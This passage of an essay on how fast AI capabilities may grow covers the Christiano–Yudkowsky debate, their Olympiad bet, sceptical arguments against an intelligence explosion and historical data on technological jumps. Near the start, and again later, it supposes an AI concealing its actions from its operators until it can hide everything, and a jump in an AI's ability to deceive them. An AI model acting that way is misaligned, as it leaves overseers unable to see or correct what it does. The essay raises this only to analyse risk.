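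Continuous progress can be fast partly because ability does not rise in proportion to technical progress. An AI built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have far less than 95% of the final system's intelligence. Impact does not rise in proportion to ability either. Alexander imagines an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

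An AI's own choices could make the break sharper. Suppose an AI wants to do something its operators would stop. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would have good reason to wait, because it would expect to be caught. Once it was confident of hiding everything, it could act. Its visible behaviour could then change suddenly, even if its ability to deceive had improved smoothly.

Yudkowsky also asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, or the currency that did a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These are weaker examples than AlphaGo. A shop slightly worse than Amazon loses most of its customers to Amazon, so companies with similar abilities can differ enormously in market value.

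Much of the disagreement is about regulation. Yudkowsky mainly expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would achieve little. He thinks regulation will limit most of the economy in a similar way until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules. Christiano replies that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips leave plenty of room for growth, and that it's unlikely every country would refuse to build them. Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument is a reason to distrust economic output as a measure of AI, but it doesn't show that AI's abilities will jump.

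Self-improvement poses a deeper challenge to the case for continuous progress. Yudkowsky objects to extending technological trends past the arrival of superintelligence when human engineers set their pace. If human engineers double the density of transistors on a chip every eighteen months, engineers who thought a million times faster would need 47 seconds, assuming only thinking took time. Christiano accepts that progress would accelerate but disputes that the acceleration would arrive all at once. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another of Alexander's essays, describes the gradual version. Early coding assistants speed up AI research a little, later systems speed it up more, and nearly human-level ones do most of the research.

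Yudkowsky answers that "before" might mean five days before, not five years. He again compares self-improvement to the nuclear pile, where a tiny change at the threshold makes an enormous difference. The analogy works best if AI does nearly all the research. While humans do most of it, an AI that is mediocre at research adds to their progress, and the total doesn't have to change abruptly.

Finally, Yudkowsky doubts that investors will know where to look. Christiano expects that nobody will be able to spend $1 billion on the crucial path to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks important technologies often come from outside the best-funded efforts, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. Trillions of dollars could go into AI while a small team builds the decisive prototype by a method that others have neglected. This is probably his best objection to the averaging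 argument, because it needs only one neglected idea that is valuable enough. The objection weakens as mainstream systems improve, because a neglected method then adds less when it arrives.

### What would count as evidence

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the debate looking for something to bet on. Christiano proposed that world output would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Normal growth was then 3 or 4%. Yudkowsky said such growth would fit Christiano's predictions much better than his own, provided that AI had clearly caused it and it wasn't just a recovery from a pandemic. He would not count it as a refutation, since AI might boost the economy for a while and still jump in capability later.

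Investment was another possible test of the two views. Christiano put spending on AI research and development at roughly $10 billion a year in 2021. He expected it to reach something like trillions before the most dramatic changes, probably with revenues in the trillions too. Yudkowsky called that scenario "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

They also discussed Codex, OpenAI's new coding system. Christiano expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, with income starting below $10 million a year and perhaps doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved so much within two years that programmers everywhere adopted it. Coding assistants did improve over many versions, as Christiano expected, but their income grew much faster than he suggested. Five annual doublings from $10 million would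 have reached only $320 million.

Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, because competitors would erode its large profit margin. He had lost a similar bet the year before. Nvidia went on to become the world's most valuable company. One company's share price is weak evidence about takeoff, but the mistake is relevant because Christiano's argument relies on competitors catching up quickly when there is a lot of money to be made.

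The hardest problem was that Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions concern the final stage of AI development. He said that the decisive technology might not stand out on existing tests at first, if it was strong at tasks that few people were measuring. Christiano accepted that a view could be right without making different predictions beforehand, but said that someone who held such a view should not claim credit whenever something surprising happened. That complaint is fair, and it applies to Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo as evidence.

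### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 they finally found a disagreement that later events would settle. They disagreed about whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is an annual contest in which the best school-age mathematicians try to solve six very hard problems, and about 8% of them win gold.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Math Olympiad in the years their bet covered. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano had begun below 4% and raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, as he explains in a comment on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest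 problem in one of those years. Both men thought gold unlikely, and they staked their reputations as forecasters instead of money.

Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it worked within the normal time limit and that the contest's coordinators graded its proofs. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result for an experimental model without tools or internet access, according to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). The prediction market resolved to yes, and a reader's comment under Christiano's post says that Christiano confirmed it. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest that year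 by Christiano's definition.

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so he earned one "bit" of credit, the base-2 logarithm of 2. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano dropped that recommendation after a reader objected that neither of them had studied the question carefully.

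Christiano had also said in advance that an AI gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, that update requires gold to be about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that isn't. This seems too much to infer from a mathematics contest, and Christiano's own caveats suggest the same. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so his theory allowed for rapid gains there, and there was almost no earlier trend for AI to break. People could also give gold a higher probability without believing in jumps. One reader gave it 30% because the task seemed easier than most people thought.

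The contest's problems were also unusually spread in difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the AI systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. Google had already announced in May that its system could solve a problem rated 30. Epoch AI was more impressed by the systems' reliability, because they produced five complete proofs with only one submission each.

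The change in scores from one year to the next looks fairly gradual. DeepMind's systems earned 28 points and a silver medal in 2024, so the gain was seven points, the value of one problem. But in 2024 experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then took two or three days. In 2025 Gemini read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. The improvement looks much larger when measured by time and human help than by medals alone.

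## The case against any intelligence explosion

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to accelerate its own development, but disagree about how smoothly. Other researchers doubt that this acceleration will amount to an explosion. They accept that AI can help improve AI, but expect obstacles such as the growing difficulty of research or slow institutional change to hold progress back.

### Chollet: a mind is one part of a larger system

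François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, notes in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that the number of scientists grew about tenfold in fifty years during the twentieth century. Yet in his view, physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He attributes this to the first people in a field making the easy, important discoveries, so that the same effort achieves less later on.

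Chollet then imagines an AI that does AI research and builds each finding into itself. He assumes that each discovery is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and that the AI's speed depends on the total value of its discoveries so far. If each discovery is worth half as much as the last, the total never exceeds twice the value of the first. The AI's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so its progress falls towards zero. It could keep a steady pace only if someone gave it exponentially growing computing power.

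Chollet's own simulation does not support the first premise. He gave a field 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another and chose the most valuable set they could complete with the effort they had. On average, the first contributed 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. If contributions had kept falling by the same ratio as between the first and second researchers, the total could never have passed about 1,307 points, but the first three researchers reached 1,357. The combined total grew roughly with the square root of the researchers' combined effort. Research in such a field gets harder, but a fast-growing workforce can keep progress accelerating until the discoveries start to run out. The model also provides no estimate of how far an AI would get before then.

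Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" adds a claim about what intelligence is. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is specialised. A human brain suits a human body and upbringing, and might not survive for long in an octopus.
2. What a person can achieve depends mostly on the tools and knowledge of their civilisation. Exceptionally clever people don't take over the world.
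3. When one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck, so systems that feed on their own output improve linearly or level off.
4. A better artificial brain will therefore not cause an explosion. Civilisation as a whole will go on improving AI at a roughly linear pace.

Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had supported his first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solver beats chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see it used this way. The theorem covers worlds without any patterns, but ours has many. Yudkowsky's example is a rule for predicting coin flips, which puts the chance of heads at (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails,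 it gives 67%. The rule starts with no knowledge of the coin, yet it learns the bias of any coin. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, which the rule can't, so some problem-solvers are more general than others in a world with patterns.

Yudkowsky disputes the second premise, arguing that all humans have nearly the same brain, so we can infer little from the differences between them about what a very different mind could do. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself, surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of the game in three days. This is a good counterexample to the idea that no single system can outdo the efforts of a whole civilisation. But Go has fixed rules and immediate feedback, which most research lacks.

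The third premise is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks, but he broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, which he blames on bureaucracy. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had ordinary computers for their experiments, progress might be 50 times faster. Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which would mean almost no speed-up. He takes a milder position in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, where he accepts that self-improvement is real and can accelerate problem-solving, but says that new bottlenecks typically prevent an explosion. The question is then how soon those bottlenecks appear.

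### Thorstad: an extraordinary claim with too little evidence

In the peer-reviewed philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues that we should, for now, give little credence to the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond humans. Such growth would be extraordinary, he argues, so anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence. He adds that several familiar forces slow growth down, and that the best-known defences of the claim fail to show that AI would escape them. He does not argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

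The proposed growth is extreme. Something that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad warns against extending such curves, citing a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad describes several forces that slow growth, and puts most weight on good ideas becoming harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks and physical limits, such as the size of atoms, also slow growth. Computers' ability also seems to grow more slowly than their hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers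 became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also cites the finding that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Proponents of an intelligence explosion also face this problem of scale, and Thorstad is right to ask what "orders of magnitude more intelligent" would mean.

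Thorstad examines a defence by the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. His example was that Alan Turing, though only somewhat better at design than an average person, helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern would last. It also isn't obvious that Turing's advantage was small.

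Bostrom's defence is more mathematical. He sets the growth rate of intelligence equal to the design effort going into it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose AI does all the design work, so that effort rises in proportion to intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty halves whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Bostrom bases this second case on computers, supposing that their capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant. According to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, doubling chip capacity took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

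But those figures also show how AI progress could accelerate despite diminishing returns. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the last. If every doubling also doubled the research workforce, each would take 43% less time than the one before, and any number of doublings would take less than two and a half times as long as the first alone. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast, but twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if no copy becomes more capable.

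Thorstad anticipates part of this reply, and says that ideas become harder to find for artificial researchers too. That is true, but as Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote, it only affects how much a fixed amount of research achieves. It does not limit how much research AIs can supply. A compute bottleneck is a stronger objection to the reply, because doubling the number of researchers could then increase useful effort by much less than a factor of two. The estimates of *r*, covered later with the mathematical models, are directly relevant to this objection.

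Thorstad also argues against a more extreme claim than an intelligence explosion requires. Years of advances could arrive in months without AI surpassing humans a thousandfold. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, and such research might be enough for a short explosion.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

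The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" has become the best-known alternative to forecasts of imminent superintelligence. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. Developers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals then start to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt to them.

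Their argument starts from the premises that AI does good or harm only when people use it, and that most limits on its use lie outside the AI, in regulation, training, organisations and the physical world. An AI cannot remove such limits by improving its own design, so even very rapid self-improvement would transform the world only gradually, over decades.

In September 2025 their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, reported that people were slow at first to adopt "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first ones, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. This fits the claim that products matter as well as capabilities, but it also shows that a barrier to adoption can disappear very quickly. *AI is not normal technology*,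 a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

The best reply to the argument from slow adoption is that a self-improvement loop inside one company doesn't need wide adoption. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals or courts to change their procedures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AIs. Capability could then explode while the rest of the economy barely changed, though slow adoption would limit the consequences, at least for a time.

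Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about capability. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, also from 2025, points out that AI already did a significant share of AI research without causing runaway progress. It lists other bottlenecks that also apply inside a company, including computing power, money, data that must come from people or the physical world, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. The two arguments are connected because a company pays for chips with income and investment that depend on customers. Slow adoption could therefore leave too little money to sustain the loop, although this would matter less if the gains came from using existing chips more efficiently.

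The time experiments take may limit how much greater intelligence speeds up research. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated agents that choose which hypothesis to test next. More intelligent agents choose better, but every agent waits equally long for a result. If one agent identifies the best hypothesis 90% of the time, another does so 10% of the time, and both otherwise guess at random, the first can be at most nine times as fast. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, as a physical experiment might, and 9.4 units when tests were digital and took one unit each.

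The simulation partly assumes its conclusion, since none of its agents can invent a faster test or learn more from the same result. Hendrik Luuk also accepts that purely digital fields are an exception. Much AI research is digital, although the largest training runs take months. The argument therefore applies more to how quickly a superintelligence could develop new physical technology than to how quickly AI could improve its own software.

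Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and that it might speed up progress in AI methods without limit. They write in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. They therefore support early warning systems for it.

### Sixty years without an explosion

A more direct argument is that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion begin. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis surveys the sixty years since Good's paper and finds no system that has kept improving itself. El Louadi writes that experiments produced modest gains, which levelled off after one or two rounds. Humans made every major breakthrough in AI design and controlled every stage of development. El Louadi concludes that we should become more sceptical of an explosion.

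Good predicted an explosion only once a machine could outdo humans at designing machines. For most of the sixty years since, no program could do useful AI research, so believers and sceptics alike should have expected no explosion. Serious attempts are recent. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) describes a company founded to build self-improving AI. In May 2026 the company had fewer than 30 employees and no product. The long wait is still evidence against the view, which Good held, that the threshold was low or close.

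El Louadi's two graphs add little to the case. The first shows steady progress with no acceleration, but El Louadi calculated its "observed" line from the growth of training compute, using a formula that converts compute into expected error. A line calculated this way could not have shown a speed-up from better algorithms. The second shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

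By the end of 2026, humans no longer controlled every stage of AI development. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several systems that improve AI with little human help. In one of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps agents according to their scores on programming tests. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. AI companies also report that AI does a growing share of their research, and a later section examines their figures.

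The claim about sustained self-improvement has held up better. People chose the tests that the Darwin Gödel Machine had to pass, and parts of its search process never changed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026) distinguishes agents that make their products more efficient, such as the training of a model, from agents that improve the research process itself. Most research agents are the first kind. Some systems do improve themselves, but it was still unclear whether their self-improvement loops could make leading AI research more efficient.

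Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, also tested whether AI could manage a whole project. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. A second model, running on different software, failed in similar ways on one of the papers.

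Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had done the work. Developers have also released stronger models since then, so the results apply to mid-2026 and don't establish a permanent limit. Still, they suggest that choosing a direction and recognising a dead end were harder to automate than running the experiments.

El Louadi is right only that no publicly known system has chosen its own research goals and kept producing better successors without people. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in the summer that humans still decided which code an AI should improve, and that Anthropic's developers had to check its work line by line. But an intelligence explosion could happen with people still involved. If AI did nearly all the work while people chose the goals and checked the results, research could still go many times faster, until the checking became the bottleneck.

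## How often other technologies have jumped

A jump in AI would be unsurprising if large jumps are common in the history of technology, but if they are rare, anyone who predicts one needs a good reason to think that AI is different. AI Impacts spent several years collecting data on how common such jumps are.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The researchers began with technologies that people thought had advanced abruptly. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of steep graphs, and offered rewards of $50 to $500, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports about ninety suggestions. For each one they took up, the researchers looked for a measure that people cared about, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. They set many suggestions aside for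 lack of data.

For each new record, they had to decide what the earlier trend would have predicted. They normally assumed progress had been either linear, adding the same amount every year, or exponential, adding the same percentage every year. When unsure, they leaned towards exponential, which usually makes a jump look smaller. If progress had clearly sped up, they started a new trend from that point.

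They then converted the jump into years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 is worth 100 years at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The jump is zero if an invention only makes up for lost time, for example by delivering a century's worth of progress after a century without any.

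Finally, a researcher judged whether each jump was "robust", AI Impacts' term for a clear break from the trend. Many were not. The data on book production, for example, has one point every fifty or hundred years, so a point that lies a century ahead of the curve is not very surprising.

### The results

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, and 20 of them had at least one jump of ten years or more. It found 88 such jumps, of which 39 were worth at least a hundred years. Only 14 of those 39 were also robust. Ten events caused those 14, since one event can affect several trends.

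*Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace's 2020 summary of the study, gives the number of trends as 37 at the beginning and 38 at the end, without explaining the difference. The 37 is probably a slip or left over from an earlier draft, because Grace also writes that 53% of trends had a jump, and the 20 trends that did are 53% of 38 but 54% of 37. AI Impacts still gave 38 when it updated the full study in March 2021.

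These are the ten events:

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
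| Paris Gun | 1918 | greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

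Some of these jumps happened because somebody sacrificed other qualities for one feature. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The German army used the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

In other cases, steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first nonstop flight therefore added more than a decade of improvements to the transatlantic speed record at once. The first intercontinental missile was even less able to start slowly, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. The fastest aeroplane on AI Impacts' list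 flew at 288. Grace notes that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is another 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gives about 7,000 years. The result depends heavily on the assumed trend. If progress is assumed to be linear rather than exponential, the same rounded figures give about three million years.

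AI Impacts measures jumps against calendar time, so a sudden increase in spending can cause one. The United States spent roughly 1% of a year's national income on the bomb within a few years, so the jump in nuclear weapons was partly a jump in inputs. But AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that with lower spending, progress would still have been abrupt, with a longer wait before powerful weapons arrived. Splitting atoms releases vastly more energy than any chemical reaction, so nuclear weapons were probably a jump relative to inputs too. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) notes that Yudkowsky's reactor analogy is a separate point, since it concerns how a single reactor behaves and not how powerful bombs became.

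The jump disappears if we look at the cost of explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton around 1920. An additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough, and it favours TNT because it leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, nuclear weapons were not obviously a cheaper way to produce an explosion. A graph of cost per ton would not have shown that they allowed one aircraft to destroy a city with one bomb.

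Penicillin is a famous breakthrough that caused no jump. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply in the 1940s, and people often credit penicillin. But AI Impacts found in *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) that the biggest departure from the trend equaled only five years of progress at the earlier rate. It also came around 1940, about two years before the country had produced enough penicillin to treat ten patients. AI Impacts finds this odd and says it may have misunderstood something. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may be part of the explanation.

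Penicillin also had a strong predecessor. A combination of arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of patients who completed the treatment, but it took about a year and had serious side effects, so perhaps only a quarter received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it. This was a huge improvement, but so was the first arsenic drug, which replaced mercury in 1910. Medicine was already advancing quickly, and penicillin continued that trend. A technology can therefore change the world within a few years without a jump in AI Impacts' sense.

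### The choice of measure

Whether a technology jumped can depend on what you measure, as the transatlantic telegraph shows. Before 1858, the fastest ships took about nine days to carry a message across the Atlantic. The first cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. That was a great advance for a 140-character message, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses as its standard. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so a study of long letters would have found no jump that year.

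The first cable failed within weeks, and a better one replaced it in 1866. Measured against the past trend, this was a second jump of more than a thousand years of progress. Korzekwa points out in *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020) that the new cable worked about as well as other good cables of the time. A sensible forecaster in 1865 would have tried to predict when someone would fund another attempt instead of extrapolating the trend.

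The assumed shape of the trend matters just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Ships did not keep following the hyperbola, and by many measures nobody built a bigger one for forty years. The same ambiguity would arise if self-improvement made AI progress hyperbolic, because that progress would be a jump relative to an exponential trend but not relative to the hyperbola.

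Jumps were also concentrated in certain kinds of measure. The study includes 16 trends in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of ships, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the product. These trends account for 73 of the 88 jumps, an average of 4.6 each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six of those 22 track how well a product does its main job, and they had two jumps between them, neither of them large.

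AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* gives an explanation much like Christiano's, that people search hard for improvements in the things they care about most and usually find many small ones. The study does not test this properly, and Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as a question for future research. Good data is also hardest to find for measures of overall value, so jumps in them are easier to miss.

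If the explanation is right, it is only partly reassuring about AI. Companies compete to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve smoothly. Few of them are trying to improve a system's ability to deceive its operators, so that ability might jump, as the size of ships did.

### The base rate and AI

AI Impacts concluded that the base rate of large jumps is "extremely low" and that it had seen no convincing argument for expecting AI to be an exception, but it called this an open question. It had reached this view by 2018, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. Google DeepMind later used the study to support the assumption of smooth progress in its safety plan.

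On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large and robust jump, or about 2% over twenty years. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because it looked for abrupt cases. The risk for AI could be higher, though, for two reasons. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, so trends that go back thousands of years may understate the modern rate. AI also has many abilities that matter, and a jump in any one of them could be dangerous. If ten such abilities each had an independent 0.1% chance per year, the chance of at least one jump in twenty years would be about 18%.

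That calculation corrects for one problem with the base rate, but not for bias in how AI Impacts chose its cases. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid that bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He read briefly about each and judged that 12, or 24%, had probably made a big jump at some point. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that a third might be too low. The group had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere rated as plausible big jumps, and three had met the standard. Applying that ratio to all 12 gives about five technologies out of 50, or 10%.

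Sempere raised his estimate of the chance that AI is the kind of technology that jumps to 30%. If it is, he puts the chance of a jump at perhaps 2% a year. He admits that he did not derive these numbers in a principled way. They imply about a 5% chance of a jump in any particular decade. The chance for a single decade matters because a sudden takeoff requires a jump at a particular stage, around human-level ability. Sempere adds that his figures might apply only while humans do the research.

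AI Impacts also answers several arguments that AI is special. One is that developers can copy a finished AI onto many computers at once, which could suddenly add a great deal of intelligence to the world. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software: a new audio player can spread just as fast, but it usually replaces one that was nearly as good. This reply has become stronger since 2018, because any new AI system would now replace capable systems already running in large numbers.

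Another argument is that a small technical gain could be enormously valuable. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the value buyers get for their money might hardly change even though bullet speed had jumped. The economics is sound, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about safety, because someone facing the new gun cares about the speed of the bullet.

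A better reply to the base rate is that some large jumps followed the discovery of new physical principles, and a new principle might make AI jump too. Nuclear weapons are one example, and superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are another. Physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found it near that limit in a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material, and a year later a related ceramic superconducted at over 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. If today's AI methods are like chemical explosives before nuclear weapons, and a much better principle remains to be found, the average technology is a poor guide to how AI will progress.

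But only these two of the ten events clearly depended on recent discoveries in basic science. Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 scientific advances of comparable importance, though probably far fewer led directly to a new capability. Penicillin was one of the 70, and AI Impacts could find no jump that it caused. So even if we knew that a fundamental discovery in AI was coming soon, a large jump would be far from certain.

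The base rate is also less comforting than it looks because AI's trends are already so steep. A commenter on Sempere's post calculated that a secret American AI project costing $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest known ones, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. People also get no warning from a smooth trend if they cannot see it or do not know what it means. Another commenter illustrated this by asking whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

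The data moderately favour smooth progress. They give good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly make a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and better reason to doubt that it will do so just as it reaches human level. A probability of around 5% for that seems reasonable before considering any evidence specific to AI. Such a jump relative to inputs should be even less likely, since extra spending explains some of the historical jumps. The data are much weaker evidence against a change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace made that count quickly and warns against relying on it. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would probably signal faster progress to come.

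## Whether AI capabilities have jumped so far

Large jumps have been rare in other technologies, but researchers can now look for them in AI's own history. Since 2022 they have argued about whether any have occurred, first using individual tasks that language models suddenly learned to do and later using indices that combine many tests.

### Emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues started the argument with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. In one, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost every arithmetic problem wrong, but accuracy rose sharply once the model reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against training compute, so these looked like jumps relative to inputs. A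 company that extrapolated from its small models would not have predicted them.

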